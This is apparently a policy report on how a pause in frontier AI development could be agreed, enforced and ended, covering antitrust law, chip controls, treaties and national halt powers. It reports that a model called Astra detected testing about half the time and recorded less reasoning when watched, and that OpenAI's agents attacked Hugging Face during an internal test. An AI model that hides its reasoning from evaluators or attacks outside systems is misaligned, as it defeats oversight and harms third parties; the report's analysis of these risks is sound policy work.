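Later in 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett worked out how a joint pause could start and end. Their proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, has five steps:

1. Each developer tests its models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses the related work.
3. The other developers hear about the failure and pause similar work.
4. Developers study the problem and add safeguards.
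5. They resume once they meet an agreed safety standard.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a coordinated pause. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, promise in advance to pause together, or hire a single auditor to test all their models. Alternatively, the law could require both the tests and the pause.

A shared auditor would help because a developer that has to stop its own work when it finds a dangerous capability has a reason not to look very hard. But a model can fool an auditor. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. If a failed test is the only trigger, a dangerous model that behaves well during tests won't set off the pause. Companies could add triggers that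 don't depend on the model's cooperation, such as an escape or a missing safeguard.

The last company to stop gains an advantage, so the agreement also needs a deadline after each notice and a rule for runs already under way. The notice is sensitive because competitors can learn from it what a rival's model can do. Restarting is no easier, because a joint restart makes every company wait for the slowest, while letting each company restart when it is ready gives an advantage to whichever is quickest to declare the problem solved.

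Amodei's essay of September 2026 is the current proposal. Its first step, embedded evaluators, would let companies check one another's promises through someone they all trust, but that trust may be hard to get. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* points out that the evaluator METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, has received funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

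In the second step, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei thinks the best way to do this is to regulate every American frontier company, since that would cover the unwilling ones. Laws take time, so he also wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments.

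A limit on speed applies all the time, whereas the pause in Alaga and Schuett's 2023 scheme begins with an alarm. Companies wouldn't have to argue about whether the alarm had gone off, but they would have to measure progress continuously. Musk endorsed the essay but said that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. An agreement to withhold capabilities from the public wouldn't restrict internal work, which is where the attack on Hugging Face came from.

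Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) notes that the first step binds only the company that proposed it, while the other two would also bind its competitors. This is a good reason to suspect Amodei's motives, but any joint pause has to bind competitors, or it would be unilateral.

### The antitrust obstacle

Anthropic can postpone a training run on its own, but it takes a legal risk if it asks OpenAI to promise the same, because the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors to agree on restraints of trade. Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) raised the problem in June, after Anthropic had suggested a coordinated, verified pause. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could treat such a deal as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. A 1984 law on joint research, since extended,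 gives what the law firm considers only partial protection.

A safety motive may not be enough to make an agreement between competitors legal. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that competitors can't defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself is bad for the public. AI companies that simply promised one another to train less would have the same difficulty.

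Lawyers disagree about agreements that are more clearly about safety. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks that preventing a catastrophe increases output and that the law permits restrictions secondary to a legitimate joint project. John Bergmayer of the campaign group Public Knowledge thinks the companies have hurt their own case by talking about slowing down. He says they could have agreed to write safety protocols together, with slower releases only as a consequence. By that reasoning, a promise not to release models that fail a common test is easier to defend in court than a promise to limit how much models improve each year.

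Four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company), accusing them of agreeing to slow AI down (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) describes the alleged victims as paying subscribers. The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies agreed on something, because executives don't break the law by separately supporting the same policy.

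Amodei asked the US government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", but the response was hostile. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that in his personal opinion "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He thought the combination would protect the leading companies from new competitors. Law360 reported the administration's view under the headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Critics of big business agree on this point, and Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

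The companies may not need an antitrust waiver to talk about safety. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reports that the three had been talking for weeks and were working on an industry standards body. OpenAI's Chris Lehane saw no need for a waiver, and several antitrust experts cited official guidance that lets competitors share information about cybersecurity. So companies can probably already exchange test methods and incident reports.

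A promise to stop training is much riskier, and officials can't remove all of that risk, because customers can sue even if a regulator decides not to. Only Congress could prevent those suits, either by passing an exemption or by ordering the pause itself, which would make an agreement between the companies unnecessary.

### Three ways for states to enforce a pause

An agreement among American companies would leave Chinese developers free to continue, so proposals for a longer pause usually involve governments. States could cap the computing power that anyone may use in a training run, or produce only chips that run existing models. They could also build AI chips that stop working unless other countries keep approving them, so that each country could disable the others' chips.

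| | Compute limit | Inference-only chips | Shared keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start a halt | The governments that set the limit | The US and China together | Any country with a key |
| Who can block it | Any country with enough chips that refuses to join | Either the US or China | Nobody, unless the rules require several countries to agree |
| How cheating shows | Missing chips, suspicious data-centre records | A huge stock of older chips doing unexplained work | Chips that run without current approval |
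| Where it breaks | Better training methods, small or scattered runs | Chips that already exist, better training methods | Tampering, and halts ordered for political advantage |

#### Compute limits

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button". Governments would agree on a compute limit, register AI chips and track them from factory to data centre. Sellers would have to check who was buying. Chips could be built to stop after a set number of calculations or when a licence expired. Inspectors would then audit data centres to back up these controls.

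The plan could cap a training run at $10^{25}$ operations and set a threshold for computing clusters at $10^{20}$ operations per second. A cluster working at that rate could reach the cap in about 28 hours. Monthly inspections would come far too late, so the plan depends on limits inside the chips as well as on audits. Not all of the hardware mechanisms are ready to use.

A fixed limit on computing power also becomes weaker as training methods improve. If better methods halved the computing power needed each year, then after five years a training run at the limit could produce a model that would originally have needed 32 times as much. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts lower the limit whenever a model reaches a known level of performance with less computing power. But *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) argues that governments may also need to restrict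 research into better methods. In the United States, a ban on publishing such research would restrict the kind of speech that courts protect most.

It is hard to choose a good limit on the size of training runs. *Is a pause enforceable?*, which introduces a comparison of eight enforcement proposals, suggests that every policy may fail once training runs are small enough to hide. This favours a high limit, because the runs it forbids would be easy to find. But *AI breakout time* points out that a high limit lets everyone get closer to dangerous capabilities, so a country that breaks the agreement needs less time to reach them. No limit works if the largest run that can be hidden is already dangerous.

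*The Closing Window* (2026) finds that governments can track new chips much more easily than chips already sold, because few factories make chips. It also warns that some changes, such as the release of AI models that act on their own, would be almost impossible to undo. These findings are a reason to start registering chips now, even for people who don't want a pause yet.

#### Chips that can't train

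In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers published a plan for a ten-year pause based on inference-only chips, which are designed to run trained models to answer requests. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. The new chips would leave out or restrict operations that training needs, and some might run only approved models. Governments would register the old chips, check that nobody was using them for training, and gradually retire them.

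The plan depends on only a few companies being able to make advanced chips. Fithian, Holliday and an economist at Berkeley explain in Mint that a single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, and that it gets its mirrors from one German company. Countries that host such suppliers could slow a superpower down, but Fithian thinks forcing a pause on a superpower would be much harder than agreeing on one.

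Fithian also argues that cheating would require an enormous operation. OpenAI probably trained Astra for four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, and he estimates that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI. Anyone cheating would have to hide a comparable operation while pretending to use the chips for something profitable. Businesses also leave records when they buy expensive equipment, because they want the tax deductions.

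These are good reasons to expect governments to notice a run like Astra's. They are weaker for the last years of a ten-year pause, when better methods might let someone match Astra with far fewer chips. Inference-only chips could worsen that problem, because people could run existing models on them to search for better training methods.

The plan would also protect the companies that already have the best models. The Berkeley authors admit that, without regulation, these companies could become "privileged monopolists". They suggest letting scientists use training chips in internationally supervised centres for declared research, which would keep some safety work going.

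#### Shared keys

With shared keys, a country wouldn't need to persuade anyone else before ordering a halt. Each AI chip could, for example, require a new digital licence every few weeks, signed by every party to the agreement. If one country withheld its signature, the chips would stop when their licences expired. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes this as the more favourable case for a treaty, but assumes that the technology won't be available and that, without it, countries would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

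Keys make missed halts rarer and wrongful halts more common. Suppose three countries hold keys, each has a 60% chance of recognising a dangerous run, and each has a 5% chance in any year of ordering a halt by mistake. If any one of them can stop the chips, they catch about 94% of dangerous runs but halt wrongly in about 14% of years. If two have to agree, wrongful halts fall below 1%, but the countries catch only 65% of dangerous runs. (The figures are invented, and they assume that the countries decide independently.)

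A government might also withhold its key to win a trade dispute. If hospitals and banks depended on the chips, this would be a powerful threat. Withholding the key would do less damage if it controlled only training chips, and a rule requiring two countries to agree to a halt would make the threat harder to carry out. If only two countries took part, though, either could use that rule to block a halt against itself.

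### How a treaty would end

Finke examined agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment. None of them sets specific conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly cover what happens when one country wants to leave early. An AI treaty needs conditions for ending the pause, because a permanent one would forgo large benefits.

He would judge an exit condition first by whether it tracks the real danger, then by how much freedom it leaves to each country, how easily everyone can verify it, and whether earlier treaties have used something similar. The main options are good at different things:

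- **No exit condition.** Under the usual rules for treaties, ending the agreement then generally requires every party's consent. One country could keep the pause going after the danger had passed.
- **A fixed term.** Everyone knows when it ends, but developers can spend the last months preparing to race, whether or not anyone has solved the safety problem.
- **A panel of experts.** They could judge the danger directly, but governments may not want to let them decide.
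- **Withdrawal after an extraordinary event.** This reassures countries that are afraid of being trapped, but they may disagree about what counts as extraordinary.

Finke recommends starting with limits for a fixed period. A new organisation, set up at the beginning, would then decide what has to happen before development can safely go further. This puts off the hardest question until people know more, but governments would have to sign before they know the terms for getting out. If the organisation can't agree on those terms, the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to keep the limits if they expire by default, and on whoever wants to lift them if they continue.

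He also allows a country to withdraw with four months' notice. He imagines a country outside the treaty that has bought enough chips to catch up and is building a data centre for them. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre is about four months, so a longer notice period could let that country catch up before the members were free to respond. But the countries that stay in the treaty might want longer notice, because a departing member may already have its data centres and could then begin a major run the day its notice expired.

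The restart can be dangerous too if countries keep building chips during the pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a lab that pauses for 12 months while its computing power keeps growing. The lab then advances faster, so it spends less time with each of the later, more dangerous models. A pause at the start adds 0.028 to the lab's accumulated risk during the pause and removes 0.201 afterwards. A pause that starts after about month 13 increases total risk because the lab holds a more dangerous model while it waits.

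This makes a fast restart look safer than critics of pauses expect. But the result depends on the assumption that the danger of each advance grows only in proportion to its speed. If rushing makes accidents disproportionately likely, a pause followed by a fast restart could make things worse. This result also conflicts with Bostrom's case for pausing late, once researchers can study the finished system.

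### Would China cheat?

Many critics expect China to sign a treaty, keep training in secret and overtake the United States. The Dossier argues that a pacing agreement with China would be impossible to verify and would slow only one country. It compares such an agreement to the Paris climate agreement, under which the US promised early emissions cuts while China's emissions could keep rising until about 2030.

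People also often argue from the record of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Washington Free Beacon notes that there were five recognised nuclear powers when countries ratified it, and that four more have since acquired the bomb. It gives American military protection most of the credit for stopping others. Whatever the reason, the outcome could have been much worse. In 1963, President Kennedy feared there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. But an AI pause may need better compliance than the treaty achieved if one secret project could endanger everyone.

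Verification is the best test of the critics' claim, because some activities are much easier to detect than others. Amodei's third step has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. His model for a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself is the SALT agreements, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that satellites can count missiles, but nobody can measure the rate of self-improvement from outside a data centre. It notes that the 1963 test ban treaty covered nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, but left out underground tests, which they couldn't. By the same logic, a first AI treaty should limit chips and very large training runs.

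Inspectors could do more than satellites if governments let them in. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention that the United States and the Soviet Union admitted each other's inspectors to their missile sites under a 1987 agreement, when neither trusted the other.

Even with good inspections, a pause can get harder to keep over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) studies a scenario in which the US and China pause in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. If both keep adding computing power, a secret advance would take either of them less and less time. Suppose a decisive secret advance would take 12 months at the start of the pause, this time halves every year, and the other side needs four months to notice and respond. The agreement then becomes unsafe after about 19 months. Countries could keep it safe for longer by detecting cheating sooner or by also limiting the growth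 of computing power, which is an argument for the inference-only chips.

The Berkeley paper answers the fear of cheating by treating the choice as a repeated game, in which countries face the same decision again and again. With the payoffs from the earlier two-developer table, cheating brings 5 once and then 1 in every later round, while restraint brings 3 each time. Restraint is then better for any country that values the next round more than half as much as the current one. But if cheating successfully once gave a country permanent dominance, there would be no later rounds in which to punish it. The New Indian Express quotes President Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins", and someone who believes this has little reason to trust a treaty.

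The same article describes how researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute modelled a race between two countries. In one outcome, called "Subversion", the leading country pauses and the other sprints to catch up. This outcome ends when the country behind becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. If that is right, Amodei's plan to restrict China's chips while seeking its cooperation neglects the more useful measure of sharing evidence of the danger with Beijing.

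Cheating also matters less if China is far behind. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. It concludes that limits on American companies' computing power would use up part of the US lead but probably not all of it, and that delaying releases might even preserve the lead. This supports a unilateral American slowdown lasting months, but not one lasting ten years.

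Talks between the United States and China are nowhere near a pause. Trump has dismissed fears about AI as a hoax. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's *Global Times* attacked Amodei's September essay as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that month, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could help each side recognise when an incident is an accident, but it doesn't limit what either side may train.

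Governments could still prepare for an agreement they don't yet want. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, aren't sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks, but they favour developing verification technology and diplomatic contacts now. This seems sensible, because neither side would accept a pause it couldn't check, and the tools for checking will take time to build.

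### Sabotage without an agreement

If states can't agree on a pause, they might try to stop one another by force. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence called "mutual assured AI malfunction". A state that seemed close to dominating the world through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, then bomb data centres if those failed. Because each state would know this in advance, none would try to dominate the others this way.

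The proposal does not require a treaty, inspectors or trust. Its supporters can also argue that it describes how governments would behave anyway, since few would let an enemy gain a decisive advantage. Nuclear deterrence has worked in a similar way for decades, at least so far.

But nuclear deterrence concerns an attack that everyone would recognise. A rival watching a data centre would have to guess whether a training run was about to produce a decisive advantage, a minor improvement or nothing. If it attacked on a wrong guess, the halt would be wrongful, and it would have attacked another country, possibly one with nuclear weapons. If it waited for proof, copies of the weights might already exist elsewhere and survive the destruction of the data centre.

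Sabotage is also a halt that nobody has the authority to order. The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against one another except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, and a training run isn't an armed attack that would justify self-defence. The country under attack would have no duty to stop training, and it would have good reason to rebuild somewhere better protected.

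Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest ways to make this less dangerous, such as agreeing in advance on how states would escalate and building data centres away from cities. They also discuss inspections, which might show a rival that a run was harmless before the rival decided to attack. States that could agree on these measures would already have much of what they need for a negotiated pause.

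## Government powers to halt a model

A government can stop a model on its own territory without a treaty, but its officials need a law that allows them to. Many countries have no such law. According to Perez, the United Kingdom, Canada, India and Australia had no binding AI statute in July 2026. The European Union, South Korea, Vietnam and China have binding rules on AI.

| Law | Who can act | What they can order | When |
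|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, article 93 | The European Commission | A company must restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | When the Commission considers it necessary and appropriate |
| EU AI Act, articles 79 and 82 | National authorities | A company must fix, withdraw or recall an AI system | When the system presents a risk, for example to health or safety |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency | A developer, provider or user must activate an emergency shutdown | When harm to people's lives or bodies is imminent |
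| Korea, Framework Act on AI | The Minister of Science and ICT | A company must end or correct a violation | After an investigation finds a breach of safety duties |
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | State agencies | Suspension, recall or reassessment of a system | After a serious incident |
| China, rules on generative AI (2023) and human-like chatbots (2026) | Several regulators | A provider must suspend or stop a service | When the provider won't correct a violation, or the case is serious |

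### The European Union

Article 93(1)(c) of the AI Act is the only binding provision Perez found that applies to a general-purpose model itself and not just to products built on it. The power is worded as a "request", but the Commission can fine a company that refuses. Article 101 sets the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million.

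Article 93 lets the Commission restrict a model on the market, withdraw it, or recall it from people who already have it. A model in training has no customers, and the Act exempts research and development done before a model goes on the market. The Commission therefore couldn't have used article 93 to stop the internal test during which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

The Commission may still be able to punish the company afterwards. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources, reports that the Commission could treat the attacks as a failure to assess risk during internal research, despite the exemption. A fine would give developers a reason to contain their tests, but it would come long after a test had gone wrong.

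The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, and it began by asking for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests covered safety, security and outside evaluation. Others, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate a model itself.

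On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' attacks on other organisations. Newsit reports that formal investigations might begin in December or January, but the Commission says it has only requested information so far. Nobody yet knows how much evidence it would want before ordering a recall.

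Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, has said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Her advice is sensible but covers only releases.

National authorities in the EU deal with AI systems, the products built on models. They can give a company up to 15 working days to fix, withdraw or recall a risky system, and can act themselves if the company doesn't. The AI Act also provides for a "stop" button in high-risk systems, but only the people who oversee the system for the company using it may press it, and officials have no power over it.

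### Korea, Vietnam and China

Korea's emergency shutdown power looks like the most direct in the table. Developers, providers and users must all comply with an order unless they have good cause not to. But the minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so an agency might order a company to use one that doesn't exist. The article itself contains no penalty for refusing. Perez doubts that the power would work in an emergency, because every central agency holds it and none is responsible for preparing to use it.

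Under Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, companies that ignore the minister's order can face an administrative fine. The order requires a breach of the law and an investigation, so it is poorly suited to a fast-moving accident. The minister would also have no grounds to act if a company had followed every rule but its model was still dangerous.

Under Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident and notify the state. Officials can also order a suspension or recall without waiting to see whether the company acts. For systems that were already running when the law took effect, officials can act on a risk of serious harm before any incident, but only during a transitional period of 12 months, or 18 months in healthcare, education and finance.

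China's rules mainly serve to control information. Under the 2023 measures, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop producing and transmitting it. Regulators usually begin with warnings, public criticism and an order to correct the problem, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. The 2026 measures, which cover chatbots that imitate human interaction, require a provider to limit or stop its service if it discovers a major security threat. They allow fines of 10,000 to 200,000 yuan, with the higher amounts for harm to life and health. Such a fine would barely affect a large AI company, so an order to stop the service is the more serious threat. Neither set of measures lets regulators halt the underlying model, which the company could go on training and using.

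### The United States

In March 2019, days after a second fatal crash, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX under a statute that let its order take effect immediately. No AI statute gives an American official a comparable power over a model. The closest provision Perez found is in a California law on labelling. If a business modifies a licensed AI system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-generated, the provider must revoke that business's licence within 96 hours, but its other customers can keep using the system.

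Officials who want to halt a model have to adapt laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) concluded that these laws couldn't support a full licensing system for frontier AI, though several could contribute to one.

#### Export controls

The government based its June 2026 directive against Anthropic's models on export controls, which let the Commerce Department require a licence before certain goods, software or technology go abroad. A former White House official explains in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that these controls can also apply inside the United States, because giving a foreign national access to controlled technology may count as a "deemed export".

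The government could refuse export licences to cut a model off from foreign customers and stop a developer's foreign staff from working on it, but American staff could still train it. Export controls therefore make sense if the danger is a foreign spy agency using the model, but they are a clumsy way to deal with a model that might escape from its developer.

Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* raises several doubts about using them this way:

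- The law defines "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. The June directive didn't identify any such item.
- In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department took the view that using software remotely isn't an export. Congress has been considering a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that current law doesn't cover it.
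- The directive relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but it applied to foreigners from everywhere.

A customer has sued to overturn the directive, arguing among other things that the government exceeded its powers.

#### Emergency powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president impose broad sanctions after declaring an emergency, but the threat must come largely from abroad and the sanctions must involve foreign interests. A president could use the Act to stop a foreign company from renting American computing power, but it would be hard to apply to an American company training a model in its own data centre. The Act also exempts informational materials, and federal judges relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok.

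The Communications Act of 1934 might give the government a more direct way to stop a training run. In a national emergency, it lets the president seize or shut down certain electronic devices, possibly including computers and servers. Bullock and colleagues thought this use unlikely. Congress had radio stations in mind when it passed the law, so a developer would have a good argument that it doesn't cover data centres.

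#### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, a US law from the Korean War, lets a president collect information from companies, give priority to certain contracts and allocate resources for national defence. The Biden administration used it to make developers report on their training runs and safety tests. A president might also use it to reserve a developer's computing power for defence work, which would indirectly halt a training run.

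Critics of the reporting rule argued that the Act is about production, not restriction. Bullock and colleagues did not find this a convincing objection to collecting information. It would be a stronger objection to an order whose real purpose was to stop a company from producing something. Congress also renews the Act for limited periods, so a president can rely on it only while a renewal is in force. The version Bullock and colleagues examined was due to expire in September 2025.

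The Act may be more useful for helping companies stop together, because it lets the president approve voluntary agreements between private companies and protect them from antitrust claims. Developers would still need the president's support, which is unlikely because the current administration is hostile to an antitrust exemption.

#### Consumer protection

The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. If a developer publicly promised to contain its models and then didn't, the FTC could treat the promise as deceptive. In 2021 the commission ordered Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with face data taken from users without proper consent. In 2024 a court order in an FTC case barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops for five years.

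These orders show that, under American law, a company can be forced to delete a model or stop using it. But the orders followed misconduct, and the FTC relied on sworn statements from the companies to confirm the deletions. If a developer had described a dangerous training run honestly, the run wouldn't be deceptive, so the FTC would have to argue that it was unfair because it was likely to injure consumers. That would be difficult if the tests were inconclusive. Bullock and colleagues thought the FTC was unlikely to use its powers to license AI.

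#### Pressure without a statute

Officials can also get a company to delay a model by asking. In June 2026, OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request, under protest, even though its agreements with the government were voluntary. In October, the leaders of President Trump's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies that they wouldn't tolerate late incident reports. The group didn't discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). One of its leaders, the Pentagon official Emil Michael, has vowed to use tools such as export controls against companies that don't cooperate (The Information, *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*).

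The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, objects that a president can now take a model off the market without meeting any threshold, publishing reasons or facing an appeal. The claim about appeals is overstated, because the June directive is already in court. The rest of the criticism is sound, and it should also worry people who want more intervention, because an official with no published criteria is free to ignore a dangerous model.

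### The survey of forty instruments

Perez checked forty laws, standards, international agreements and company policies for a binding requirement to stop. He counted three kinds: a public power to order a halt, a private duty to carry one out, and a duty to build in the ability to halt. Seven of the forty had at least one of these. They are the EU's AI Act, California's labelling law, Vietnam's law, and two instruments each from Korea and China. Only the EU, Vietnamese and older Korean laws provide a way to stop a system while it is running.

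The figure of seven out of forty slightly understates how much the law requires. The forty entries include thirteen very similar American statutes on companion chatbots, none of which requires a halt. Counting these as one entry reduces the total to 28. Several of the others are company policies or technical standards, which are not expected to be binding. Of the 16 national and regional entries that remain, seven have a binding requirement, although California's protects labels and has little to do with danger.

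The survey also covers only rules written specifically for AI. It leaves out, for example, vehicle codes, under which California suspended a driverless-taxi company's permits in 2023, and export-control law, which was the basis for a major government halt in 2026.

### What stopped harmful AI in practice

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses, to find out how often anyone stops a harmful system. He took the records up to May 2026, set aside 80 to develop his method, and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. They assessed whether AI was central to each harm, what stopped the system, and whether it could have been stopped. Perez settled some disagreements himself and the rest by fixed rules, which favoured the answer less helpful to his argument when a case was too close to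 call.

The analysis covers 1,213 incidents, excluding 187 in which AI was incidental. In 972 of them, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Government agencies ordered 58 of the 241 stops and courts ordered 41, so public bodies ordered stops in about 8% of all incidents. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, platforms or cloud providers cut systems off in 34, and built-in technical cutoffs worked in only 32.

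The 80% figure depends partly on what counts as a stop. After a security robot ran into a small child at a Californian shopping mall in 2016, the mall took its robots out of service within days. This does not count as a stop in the study because the harm was already over. That definition is reasonable for a study of interrupting harm, but it excludes action taken to prevent another accident.

In 340 of the 972 cases, someone could have stopped the system and didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but something was missing. The missing element was legal authority in 506 cases and technology in 126, but the balance varied a great deal:

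| Cases where a stop was possible but absent | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 |
| Harm to society | 129 | 14 |
| Harm from information | 236 | 50 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| *All cases* | *506* | *126* |
| Agentic systems only | 5 | 30 |

The figures for agentic systems, which act over many steps with little supervision, are a weak guide to AI agents in a developer's data centre. They cover only 35 cases, mostly involving vehicles and robots.

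The 506 figure, and so the claim that law is usually the missing part, depends heavily on one of Perez's rules. He told the models to treat deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as a legal gap, because he thought the main thing missing was a duty to remove them. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases. Excluding those cases entirely lowers the legal share from 80% to 67%. Counting them as technical failures instead, on the view that nobody can reliably screen such content in advance, lowers it to 41%.

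The two models also disagreed on what stopped the system in 20% of incidents, and on whether a stop was possible in 40%. When Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which they had agreed, he changed five. Quiet, successful stops rarely make the news, so the database probably overstates how often nobody acts.

A bigger limitation for frontier developers is that the database covers systems already in use and contains almost nothing about training. It also ends before the attack on Hugging Face.

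### Stages that no public body can reach

Governments' powers to halt a model are strongest once it is in service. Even then, no AI law in Perez's survey covers the servers, chips or power supply that the model runs on, so an order to one company may not stop an agent that runs across several.

At release, the European Commission can keep a model off the European market, and Chinese regulators can suspend a service. No American regulator has clear power to block a release to American customers.

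Government powers to halt a model cover almost no internal use. A developer in California could spend a year using an unreleased model to build its successor, and neither the Commission nor any American regulator would have clear authority to stop it. Korea's and Vietnam's powers might cover a system that a company uses only internally, but the best-known frontier developers do their main work elsewhere.

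No public body has a clear power to stop pretraining or reinforcement learning because of what the finished model might do. Among the documents surveyed, only the developers' own policies and the voluntary commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024 deal with halting development. Korea's emergency shutdown comes closest among the laws, since it applies to AI developers, but an agency would have to show that harm to life was imminent, which would be very hard halfway through a training run. A court could in principle order a developer to stop training, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI may test how much a judge is willing to order.

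## The June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models

American officials have no clear legal power to take an AI model out of service, but in June 2026 a letter from the Commerce Department had that effect within hours. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was released to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was released only to a small group of trusted organisations for use in defending computer systems.

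### From release to return

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). According to Bloomberg, which saw a copy, Anthropic would need a licence, "until further notice", to give either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, and would face criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed (News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The law firm HSF Kramer says the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic turned both models off for every customer that evening and left its older models running.

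On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's own foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first because the government knew who would be using it. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days.

### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* traces the full shutdown to the rule on deemed exports, which extends export controls to foreign nationals inside the United States. Lutnick's letter covered a customer in Paris, a Canadian living in Seattle and some of Anthropic's own engineers.

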